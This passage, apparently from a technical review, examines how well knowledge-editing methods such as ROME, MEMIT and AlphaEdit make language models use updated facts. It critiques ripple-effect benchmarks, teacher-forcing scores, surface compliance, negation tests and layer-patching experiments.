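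If even a few dozen questions remained, chance can't explain the zeros, and the methods failed under these conditions. But locate-then-edit methods can sometimes pass. On GPT-2, MEMIT averaged 39.1% on this criterion across the three sets of edits, and ROME 37.7%.

MEMIT's other 2025 scores also suggest that something besides the sample changed. It scored 13.1% on subject aliasing, while no weight-editing method in the 2023 tests scored below 86.8%. If an edit about Prince has taken effect, the model should rarely fail because a question uses his full name, so many of MEMIT's edits may not have taken effect.

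Huang and colleagues report much higher logical generalization scores for popular subjects, 60.5% for AlphaEdit and 58.3% for MEMIT, both with Llama 3 8B. They used 839 edits, so sample size is less of a concern. But in this experiment, unlike the one that produced the ripple rates, they had every method edit a set of related facts along with the target. If one of those edits places the tower in Italy, the model doesn't have to infer that from the move to Rome. So the higher scores at least partly measure how well the methods write several facts at once. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back some of the related facts would test generalization better.

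### Edits to hierarchies and concepts

Some facts have more consequences than others. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by arranging facts in a hierarchy, with broad concepts at the root, subtopics in the middle and specific facts at the leaves. They used AlphaEdit to edit facts in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, for example changing the date of the discovery of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955. They conclude that edits tend to alter related facts that should stay the same.

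The evidence for this conclusion is weak. To measure excessive spread, Luo and colleagues subtracted the model's accuracy on multi-hop questions from 100%. But a model can get such a question wrong either because the edit spread too far or because it didn't spread far enough, and the measure can't distinguish the two. They also write in the introduction that the problem is greatest at the higher levels of the hierarchy, but in the results section that it is greatest at the lower levels. They assign the levels inconsistently too, treating the question of when the double helix was discovered as a leaf in one place and a root in another.

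Many of the scores are also hard to distinguish from guessing. Each question has four options, and the scores for individual AlphaEdit edits are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each score is based on 24 questions. A model that guessed at random on 24 questions would usually score between 8% and 42%, and most of Llama 3 8B's scores fall in that range.

A larger test on unrelated subjects gives a more reliable result. After the researchers edited facts at the middle level of the hierarchy using a single training example, Llama 3.2 3B scored about 59%. With 100 examples, it scored between 23% and 27%, no better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 81% in both cases. A small model may therefore fail a question about a consequence because the edit has damaged the model as a whole. Testers should include some unrelated questions to detect this damage.

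Editing a concept raises a similar problem, because changing a definition should also change what it covers. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that editing could change a model's definition of a concept without changing which things the model counted as instances of it. For example, an edited model might define a mammal as an animal that lays eggs but still classify dogs as mammals and hens as something else.

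This resembles the native case, in which models defined a concept correctly and then misclassified examples of it. After an edit, though, the model's old classifications may be accurate about the real world and wrong only under the new definition. A model that was very good at applying the original concept might therefore do especially badly on this test.

### Real updates that conflict with what a model holds

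Counterfactual edits like these are convenient for testing, but most people who update a model want to correct it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, criticize the use of examples such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and they built the TRACK benchmark from real facts instead. It has 1,500 questions, divided equally among three subjects:

- questions that link several facts from Wikidata, such as where the current British prime minister's spouse was born
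- programming tasks that depend on the current versions of software libraries
- mathematics problems that depend on intermediate results

TRACK first finds out which of the necessary facts a model lacks. It asks the model for each fact ten times and treats the fact as known if the correct answer is the most common one. It then adds the missing facts to the prompt and asks the full question. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers with and without those facts in the prompt.

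| Model | Wikidata, without | Wikidata, with | Code, without | Code, with | Math, without | Math, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 26.8 | 91.6 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 | 93.7 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 94.0 | 98.7 |

In the table, supplying correct facts had its largest effects on Wikidata questions, where it improved the Qwen and GPT models' scores. Llama's score on those questions stayed flat, which is surprising because Qwen 3 1.7B, a much smaller model, reached 90.9% with the facts. Llama's result may reflect how it handled the prompt as much as its ability to reason. Feng and colleagues emphasize that supplying correct facts can make a model worse, but the declines in the table are within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for most of these scores.

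The small gains on code and math don't clearly show a failure to apply facts, because models already knew more of the facts in those subjects and the prompt had less to add. Programming also takes skills beyond knowing facts about a library. On the programming tasks, 77.0% of o4-mini's answers used all the necessary facts, but only 40.6% both used them all and produced a working program.

Some models did worse when the prompt listed more facts. When it combined the missing facts for 500 questions, the share of Wikidata answers that were correct and used all the necessary facts fell from 83.6% to 22.2% for Qwen 3 1.7B but stayed at 70.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. A model may therefore use an update when it is the only one in the prompt but miss it among hundreds of others.

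TRACK's contrast between training a model on facts and putting them in the prompt is similar to the one in RippleEdits. Qwen 3 8B answered 26.8% of the Wikidata questions correctly with no help, 28.4% after fine-tuning on the missing facts, and 91.6% with those facts in the prompt. TRACK doesn't include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so its results don't show whether those methods would have done better than fine-tuning.

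The benchmark also provides less evidence about conflict than suggested, because it counts every fact the model doesn't know as conflicting with what the model holds. A model that names the previous prime minister does hold a conflicting fact, but a model that has never learned where a politician's spouse was born has nothing to overwrite, and the scores combine the two cases.

### When the right consequences are unclear

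The main objection to all these tests, as the Champ de Mars example showed earlier, is that someone has to choose what follows from a false fact. A model's unexpected answer might be correct in a different but equally coherent world where that fact is true.

One example in RippleEdits gives Prince a new sibling, Carminowe. Under the relation specificity criterion, this edit should leave Prince's mother unchanged. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a question-generation rule that assumes siblings have the same mother, so Prince should now have Carminowe's mother. Carminowe could instead have Prince's mother, or the two men could be half-brothers with different mothers. The edit doesn't determine which of these is right, and a model could lose points for any of them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

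The objection is weaker for some criteria than for others. An edit about Prince applies to Prince Roger Nelson in any coherent world, because they are the same man. Multi-hop questions are nearly as safe from the objection if the tester assumes that every fact outside the edit stays the same. If the tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy. An edited model could consistently place the tower in France if it also placed Rome there, but the tester can check for this by asking it which country Rome is in. If the answers are Italy for Rome and France for the tower, they are inconsistent in any coherent world.

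Real changes best answer the objection that invented facts have uncertain consequences, because the consequences of real changes are known. When Rishi Sunak became prime minister, for example, the question of who was married to the prime minister had only one right answer. Yet MEMIT did even worse on MQuAKE's real changes than on its invented ones, which such uncertainty can't explain.

For an invented edit, a tester can remove much of the uncertainty by writing down the consequences before making the edit, as Slocum and colleagues do when they describe the world in which a fact holds. But if the model is also trained on this description, it may see the answers to the test. The tester would have to leave some consequences out of the training text and ask only about those, choosing ones that follow from the rest of the description.

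## Telling a changed fact from a copied answer

Tests of ripple effects usually exclude failed edits, which testers identify by asking the model a direct question. An edited model can pass this check without having replaced the old fact. The scoring may be too lenient, or the edit may have taught the model to produce certain words after a certain kind of prompt while the old fact still determines its other answers.

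### Teacher forcing

Many editing studies score answers with teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks whether it predicts the next one. Suppose an edit should make a model name John Russell Hind as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and each word of the name is one token. Without teacher forcing, the edited model starts with "James" and names someone else. With teacher forcing, it still gets the first token wrong, but the tester then supplies "John" and the model predicts "Russell". Given "John Russell", it predicts "Hind". The model therefore scores two out of three, even though it would not have written the name on its own.

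*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) attributes part of the reported success of editing methods to teacher forcing, which prevents an early mistake from leading to later ones. This raises scores because tests give partial credit. On ZsRE, a common set of questions for editing, a model that predicts three of four tokens correctly scores 0.75, according to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025). A model that always writes its most probable token gets all four right with teacher forcing exactly when it would begin its own answer with those four. Giving no partial credit would therefore remove most of the inflation.

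In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the same edits to Llama 3 8B in three ways. They made the edits with AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that computes the weight changes) and UltraEdit (which needs no such training). The table shows efficacy in percent.

| Method | With teacher forcing | Without it, exact wording | Without it, judged by another model |
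|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

With teacher forcing, the model scored 45.7% on the corrections before any edits were made. Partial credit would roughly account for AlphaEdit's drop from 96.2% to 78.0%. If a model predicts each token correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a four-token answer correctly about 85% of the time (0.96⁴). Requiring the exact wording lowers the score a little further. The judging model was more lenient about wording but was instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, which may be why it gave RLEdit a lower score than exact matching did.

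The drop without teacher forcing can be much larger. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) applied edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE one at a time and tested the model after the last one. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% without it on Llama 3.1 8B, and 98.6% and 20.1% on Qwen2.5 7B. Partial credit can't explain the Qwen result, because a model that predicts nearly every token correctly should complete most short answers. The edited Qwen also did better on paraphrases written as questions (38.9%) than on the original unfinished sentences, so the prompt format probably mattered too.

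Comparing probabilities, the lenient test described earlier, can also make an edit look more successful than it is. Pohl and colleagues edited GPT-J with MEMIT and tested it on CounterFact, a set of false edits. The edited model passed 86.6% of the test cases when they compared probabilities and 46.2% when it had to write the answer. MEMIT ranked first of four editing methods on the first measure and third on the second.

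### Surface compliance

Even a model that writes the new answer without help may not choose it when the old answer is also an option. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. They tested it with 1,000 ZsRE facts, each with three different answers: the one the unedited model gave, the true one, and a false alternative. For the discoverer of 14 Irene, these were Aubert, John Russell Hind and Karl Ludwig Harding. The edits corrected the model by replacing its answers with the true ones, unlike the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

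After the edits, the researchers gave the model each question with the old and new answers as options, and it replied with a letter. One version of the test forced a choice between these two answers, and another added the option "I am uncertain / not sure". The researchers also put passages in the prompt to see what would change the model's choice. The table shows how often it chose the new answer, as a percentage.

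| Passage in the prompt | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| For the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| For the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| For the false alternative | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

With RLEdit, the model produced the new answer for 72.5% of facts but chose it for only 41.9%. If both scores cover the same facts, the model produced the new answer but did not choose it for at least 30.6% of them. The minimum is 21.2% for UltraEdit and zero for AlphaEdit, where the model chose the new answer slightly more often than it produced it. Surface compliance was therefore common with RLEdit and UltraEdit but not clearly present with AlphaEdit.

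In the model edited with RLEdit, the new answer's log probability exceeded the old answer's by an average of 8.17 when the prompt contained only the question. With natural logarithms, that makes the new answer typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. Yet the same model usually chose the old answer when the prompt included both.

The choice scores are less precise than they look. Gu and colleagues write that models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model and were more often uncertain, but in their table both score slightly higher than the unedited model. The two versions of the test might explain the difference. With other wordings, the unedited model chose the true answer about 40% of the time when given two options and 50% when given three. Reversing the order of the answers made little difference. A change of prompt can therefore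 produce a difference as large as RLEdit's 8-point gain over the unedited model, but not one as large as its 31-point gap between producing and choosing the new answer.

Supporting passages had the largest effect. A passage supporting the new answer brought every model, including the unedited one, to about 90%. A passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. The instructions were to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge, so following the passage isn't necessarily a mistake. But a correction is of limited use if it disappears whenever a search returns an outdated page.

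An irrelevant passage, such as one about a Scottish country house, lowered AlphaEdit's score by 10 points and each of the other models' scores by 16 to 20. A passage supporting the false alternative lowered AlphaEdit's score to 53.6%, and models chose "uncertain" more often when they had that option. That is a sensible reply when the passage supports an answer that isn't on the list.

Editing can change how a model treats passages in general, so these reactions may have little to do with the edited facts themselves. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested how a model chooses between its own answer and a passage's answer on unedited facts. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The model's score on the MMLU exam questions stayed the same, but its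 error rate on the most confident quarter of these choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

### Editing the same fact again

Gu and colleagues then edited the same 1,000 facts twice more. The second round installed the false alternatives, and the third restored the true answers. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current target 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. The figures were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8% for RLEdit, and 37.3%, 8.0% and 34.2% for UltraEdit.

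The researchers conclude that conflicting edits leave lasting traces that make a fact harder to restore. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that the accumulated edits damaged the model more generally. By the third round the model had received 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks fell as the number of edits grew. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a comparison model with 2,000 edits to other facts between the first round and the last. Under either explanation, someone who maintains an edited model may find that reversing a bad edit doesn't restore the earlier behavior.

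### Confirming both answers

The updating experiment by Davidson and colleagues shows another way for an old fact to survive. After their eight models had learned the invented facts, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training on those sentences alone. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked yes-or-no questions, they confirmed both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state.

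No training sentence denied the old answer, which explains the result better than a general tendency to say yes. The models rejected other false statements, such as that the invented drug Hoibalbali cures malaria, about as often as before. Real-world updates often don't deny the old answer either. For example, an article about a new office holder may not state that the previous one has left.

Confirming both answers isn't always a contradiction, though. One drug can cure two diseases, and one disease can have two cures, so a model could reasonably add the new fact to the old one. The result is more worrying for relations that allow only one answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

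This is different from surface compliance, because the models did recognize the new answer. Davidson and colleagues didn't make the models choose between the two answers, so the experiment doesn't show which they would have picked. The researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of each fact, which may teach a model more than a locate-then-edit method does with one prompt.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a given song had held a given rank in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten, and they were worst when the weeks were adjacent. A new chart doesn't make last week's false, and a model that remembers only roughly when a song was popular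 would make the same mistakes, so the test is better evidence of confusion about dates than of old facts surviving an update.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edits work through shortcuts. Editing methods look for the smallest change to a model that produces a chosen output. Researchers fool image classifiers in a similar way, by finding the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen label, and that change is unrelated to what the image shows. An edit might likewise link a name to an answer without changing the model's information about the person.

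They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models and four sets of facts, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then used two simple tests:

- In the negation test, the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not write "English".
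- In the true-or-false test, the model judges the statement that her mother language is English.

The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, in percent. A low score is better in the third column.

| Set of facts | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |
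| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |

The researchers also edited the model with the negated sentence, so that it learned "is not English". When they gave it the ordinary sentence, it still wrote the target 83.0% of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

The design of these methods makes such failures likely. They compute the key for an edit at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". Since the model processes text from left to right, that key is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Later layers can still use the word "not", but the edit includes no example where the model should not give the new answer.

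Still, Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that all nine methods collapse on all four sets. On Wiki-CounterFact, no method made Llama write the new answer after "is not" more than 8.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues also don't report what the unedited models write after "is not". If the unedited Llama often completes the negated sentence with "French", it handles negation of native facts just as badly, and the weakness comes from the model rather than the edit.

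The true-or-false test is closer to recognition as defined here, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the production scores. Liu and colleagues left out facts for which the model answered "true" both before and after the edit. If a model accepts 80 of 100 new statements after the edit, including 30 it had already accepted, it scores 50 out of 70, or 71%, instead of 80%. This avoids crediting the edit for those 30 facts, but it also lowers the score. The researchers also instructed the model to be a strict fact-checker, which could make it more likely to reject a surprising statement.

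The test contains no false statements, so a model that always answers "true" would do well. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 7B answered "true" to 74.1% of the new statements after edits with the EMMET method, although it produced only 38.2% of the new answers. With most of the other methods, it answered "true" to between 12% and 17% of the statements. It is unlikely that EMMET alone gave the model a deeper grasp of the facts. A stronger tendency to answer "true" would be a simpler explanation.

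### Whether the order is really reversed

Models usually recognize native facts more reliably than they recall them. The reverse is often true of edited facts, as the table shows. All figures are percentages. Jung and colleagues developed the GLIME method.

| Test | Model and method | Produces the new answer | Chooses or accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or new answer (Gu and colleagues) | Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
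| Same | Llama 3, RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| Same | Llama 3, UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |
| Four options (Jung and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 43.4 |
| Same | Llama 3.1, GLIME | 83.0 | 63.3 |
| True or false, Multi-CounterFact (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 76.5 |
| True or false, Wiki-CounterFact (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 65.4 | 65.8 |

The reversal comes partly from the options. WikiProfile's false options are plausible, but the model has no particular bias toward them, whereas an edited model has to choose the new answer over the one it gave before the edit. That choice is hard, since even the unedited Llama chose the true answer over its own only 33.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A low score after an edit therefore can't be fairly compared with a high score on WikiProfile.

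Comparing the gains from editing is fairer, because the options were the same before and after. The unedited model produced the true answer for 18.1% of facts and chose it for 33.7%, and choice is usually higher than production for native facts. RLEdit raised production by 54 percentage points but choice by only 8, and UltraEdit raised them by 40 and 4. AlphaEdit raised them by 60 and 46. Before the edit, the model usually gave the old answer, so the new answer had to replace it in both tests. It generally did when the old answer wasn't in the prompt, but not when it was.

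The true-or-false results suggest that the old answer's presence isn't the whole explanation. The model saw only the new statement in that test, yet it usually accepted new statements less often than it had produced new answers. The strict instructions and the omitted facts may account for some of this gap, but probably not for a fall as large as the one on MQuAKE, from 91.4% to 33.5%.

Another possible cause is damage to the model's ability to take the test. Jung and colleagues gave the model four options: the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and "uncertain". GLIME trains the model on both the new facts and general examples of better and worse replies. Without the general examples, the model still produced the new answer 82.6% of the time, but it chose that answer from the four options only 1.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The general examples may have preserved the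 model's ability to follow the instructions and reply with a valid option, since they didn't contain the new facts and could hardly have taught it which answers were true.

The results for WISE, a method that keeps edits in a separate memory, support the same conclusion. The model produced 19.3% of the new answers but never chose any of them. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 53.2% to 20.9%, while its score on the ARC science questions barely changed.

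The reversal therefore occurs in some edited models, but it isn't a general property of edited facts. AlphaEdit showed no reversal in one study and a 17-point gap in another, which used a different version of Llama, false edits instead of corrections, and more options. None of these studies compared edited and native facts in the same model with equally tempting wrong answers.

A tester can get closer to that comparison by giving the model four tasks for each edited fact. The model first answers an open question, scored without teacher forcing. It then chooses between the new answer and the old one, and between the new answer and plausible answers it never gave. Finally, it judges the old and new statements separately, along with some unrelated false ones. If the model chooses only the old answer over the new one, the old fact has survived the edit. If it chooses other answers over the new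 one as well, it has probably learned little more than what to write. The tester should also ask about some unedited facts before and after the edit, because a similar drop in accuracy on those would mean the edit has damaged the model's general ability to answer such questions.

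## Finding why a stored fact goes unused

Tests of a model's answers can show that it has a fact and fails to use it, but not why. To find the cause, researchers change the hidden states the model computes while answering, or train small models on text they control completely. The table lists the main explanations and an experiment relevant to each. Several explanations could apply to the same failure.

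| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| A newly learned fact is available in some layers, but not in the ones that combine facts | Copy a hidden state between every pair of layers and see which copies fix the answer |
| The model reaches the first fact too late to use it for finding the second | Copy a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one |
| The model never practiced combining the fact with others | Train a model from scratch with some facts appearing only on their own |
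| An edit changed the wrong layer for the question | Make the same edit at different depths |
| An edit reaches only facts that depend on the same weights | Compare the weights that matter for each fact, then make the edit |
| An edit outweighs the old fact without removing it | Remove part of the edit and see whether the old answer returns |
| The information is in the hidden states but has little effect on the answer | Train a classifier to find the information, then change the hidden states |

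### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular hidden state affects the answer. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save the hidden state of one token at one layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, but replace the hidden state of a chosen token at a chosen layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual and see whether the answer changes.

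For example, the first prompt could ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the second which city the Colosseum is in. If replacing the state for "Colosseum" with the saved state for "Tower" changes the second answer from Rome to Paris, the saved state contained enough information for the later layers to produce "Paris".

Researchers can also use patching to break a correct answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, run a question normally, run it again with random noise in the subject, and then copy one noisy hidden state into the normal run. The effect of token i at layer l is

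E(i, l) = P(normal) − P(patched)

where each P is the probability of the correct answer. A large drop means that the model depended on the state that the noisy one replaced.

Patching gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. But a hidden state contains much more than one fact, and almost any large disturbance will change some answers. A good experiment therefore also copies in unrelated states to see how many answers change anyway.

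### Memorized facts in the wrong layers

Dai and colleagues used patching in their July 2026 study of the knowing-using gap. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, and first checked that the facts were new to their six models, which answered no more than 6% of the questions about them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about single facts and tested them on two kinds of questions that the training left out:

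- **Chaining.** The model learns that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then has to say which drug targets genes that embryos express.
- **Intersection.** The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB also carries propiolactone. It then has to say which protein carries both.

Intersection questions are much easier because their answer is also the answer to both trained questions. A model that has learned to output "ALB" for either drug can get the question right without comparing the two.

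Dai and colleagues measure the gap in two ways:

accuracy gap = A_mem(T_max) − A_gen(T_max)

time lag = T_gen − T_mem

A_mem is accuracy on the trained questions, and A_gen is accuracy on the chaining or intersection questions. Both are measured after T_max, the last pass through the training data. T_mem is the first pass after which the model has memorized the facts. T_gen is the first of ten consecutive passes after each of which it answers the new question correctly.

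When Qwen2.5 3B trained with LoRA on the facts for one chaining question at a time, it memorized them after an average of 10.9 passes and could answer the question after 16.9, a lag of 6.0 passes. That average lag covers only the runs that succeeded, and only 32% of all runs ended with a correct answer. The 32% may overstate how often the model combined the facts, because it had learned only two answers, a gene and a drug, and could choose the drug without combining anything.

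Training on 1,000 facts at once makes such guessing harder. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 99.6% of the trained biomedical questions but only 12.4% of the chaining questions.

To find out whether the model had the information it needed, the researchers used a method they call self-patching, which copies hidden states within a single question. They saved the hidden state for "embryo" at one layer and put it in the same position at another layer, so the patch added no outside information. They tried every pairing of the model's 28 layers, a total of 784 combinations, including 28 that change nothing. The table compares the result with three other scores on the chaining questions.

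| What the researchers did | Attempts per question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the question normally | 1 | 12.4 |
| Asked for two written reasoning steps | 1 | 39.0 |
| Copied in the state from an unrelated question | 28 | 19.4 |
| Copied the question's own state between layers | 784 | 50.4 |

The 50.4% is an upper bound. A question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and only someone who already knows the answer can pick out that pair. The control with unrelated states had far fewer chances to succeed, so part of the difference between 19.4% and 50.4% may come from the number of attempts. Dai and colleagues also undervalue the reasoning prompt, which reached 39.0% in one attempt.

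Comparing different words in the question is a better control. Moving the state of the first entity fixed 64.1% of the questions the model had failed, while moving the state of a randomly chosen token fixed 13.6%, so something about the entity's own state clearly mattered.

The researchers repeated the scan during training. Before the model had memorized the facts, almost no copy helped. Once it had memorized them, some copies worked, although the model still failed without a patch. At that point, among the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one pair of layers fully restored the answer in 73% with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% with Qwen2.5 7B, while the unpatched models answered correctly in 12% and 5%. With more training, more pairs worked, until the model needed no patch. In the failed runs, the number of working pairs stopped growing early. Dai and colleagues explain that once a model gives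 the trained answers, it has almost no prediction error left, so further training hardly changes its weights.

They conclude that fine-tuning makes a fact available in early or late layers, while the model combines facts in the middle ones. Consistent with this, the most effective copies went from early or late layers into the middle. But copying a late state to the middle also lets the model process it a second time, and copying an early state there removes what the layers in between had added. Either change could help even if the fact was never in the wrong layers. The experiment shows that the model had enough information to answer many of these questions, but it shows less clearly what prevented the model from answering them.

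### Training the middle layers to match later ones

The same hypothesis led Dai and colleagues to a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. While the model learns the single facts, an extra term in the training loss pulls the entity's hidden state in a middle layer toward its state in a later one:

loss = answer loss + λ × average of ‖h(i, middle) − h(i, late)‖² / ‖h(i, late)‖²

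The average is over the entity's tokens, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the middle state toward the late one. Training treats the late state as fixed, so only the middle state moves. The middle layer is halfway through the model, and the late layer is three-quarters of the way through. The trained model needs no patching. The table shows how often it answered chaining questions correctly with λ = 1.

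| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the extra term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

Recall of the trained facts stayed at about 98%. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, but the gains were far below what seemed possible from the patching results, where Qwen2.5 3B reached 54.2% with the best pair chosen for each question.

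The pilot runs also make it less clear why the method works. Pulling layer 11 of Qwen2.5 3B toward layer 18 raised the model's score from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 instead raised it to 15.9%. If the problem were that facts sat in later layers, only the first change should have helped. Making the layers more alike may help in itself.

### The order of the layers

A model can also fail a multi-hop question because each layer runs only once per token. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layer 15 and the model doesn't reach Lennon until layer 20, it can no longer use them.

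Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They copied hidden states into a prompt that led the model to describe what each one contained. They excluded a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if a model could answer it from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since the model then didn't need to identify Lennon. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity (here Lennon) first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

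They then took questions that a model got wrong even though it had both of the facts needed, and copied hidden states from later layers into earlier ones. In 32% to 66% of these cases, at least one copy produced the right answer. This method was the forerunner of self-patching. Its scores are also an upper bound, because a question counts as solved if any copy works, and a model with 32 layers offers 496 ways to copy a state backward.

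More direct evidence that the first step comes too late is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3.0 layers later for failed questions than for successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Lateness also can't explain why Dai and colleagues could fix answers by moving an early state to a later layer, since that leaves the model fewer layers to work with.

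On longer questions, models don't work through the facts in a strict order. Liu and colleagues examined MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers early and selects among them later. An answer readable at layer 4 might be little more than a good guess from the question's wording, but either way the model isn't simply working through one fact after another.

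### ROME edits at different depths

Layer order matters more for an edit, because ROME puts the new fact in only one layer. In January 2026, He, Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with two-hop questions from MQuAKE (*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*). One question is which country the world's tallest building is in. A first-hop edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France. A second-hop edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the answer becomes Spain.

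The table shows the percentages of correct answers to a reworded direct question about the edited fact and to the two-hop question. The researchers used 240 first-hop edits and 359 second-hop edits.

| Layers edited | First-hop edit, direct | First-hop edit, two-hop | Second-hop edit, direct | Second-hop edit, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
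| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

First-hop edits worked best in an early layer and second-hop edits in a late one, as the layer-order account predicts. First-hop edits did worse in late layers partly because edits there often failed even on the direct question. ROME uses the subject's key to determine where to write an edit, and the keys for two wordings of the same prompt grow less similar with depth, so a late edit may not apply when the wording changes. Dividing each two-hop score by the direct score roughly corrects for this. From layer 5 to layer 20, the corrected score falls from 31% to 10% for first-hop edits and rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits, so the depth of the edit still matters.

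This may help explain why AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored zero on the RippleEdits questions that don't name the edited subject. To answer those questions, the model must recall another fact before the edited one, and an edit in early layers is poorly placed to supply a fact at the second step.

A user can't know in advance whether a two-hop question will need the edited fact in its first or second hop. He et al. therefore wrote the same fact into several layers, a method they call redundant editing. Editing six layers raised the average two-hop score across first-hop and second-hop edits from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from second-hop edits, as the score for first-hop edits fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

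That gain is hard to interpret because, after a second-hop edit, the right answer to the two-hop question is the edited answer itself, here "Spain". A model that outputs "Spain" for many buildings will answer correctly without combining any facts. On a separate test, six-layer editing lowered specificity from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the model usually ranked the new answer higher for other subjects too. Its text also became much more repetitive.

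First-hop edits give some idea of how strong this tendency is, because the edited answer is the wrong answer to the full question. The six-layer model often answered "Eiffel Tower" when the question asked for a country. When the researchers removed the first-hop answer from the model's possible outputs, it answered more questions correctly. Of the questions it got right with that answer removed, it had missed 55.8% with the answer available, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model.

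### Practice at combining facts

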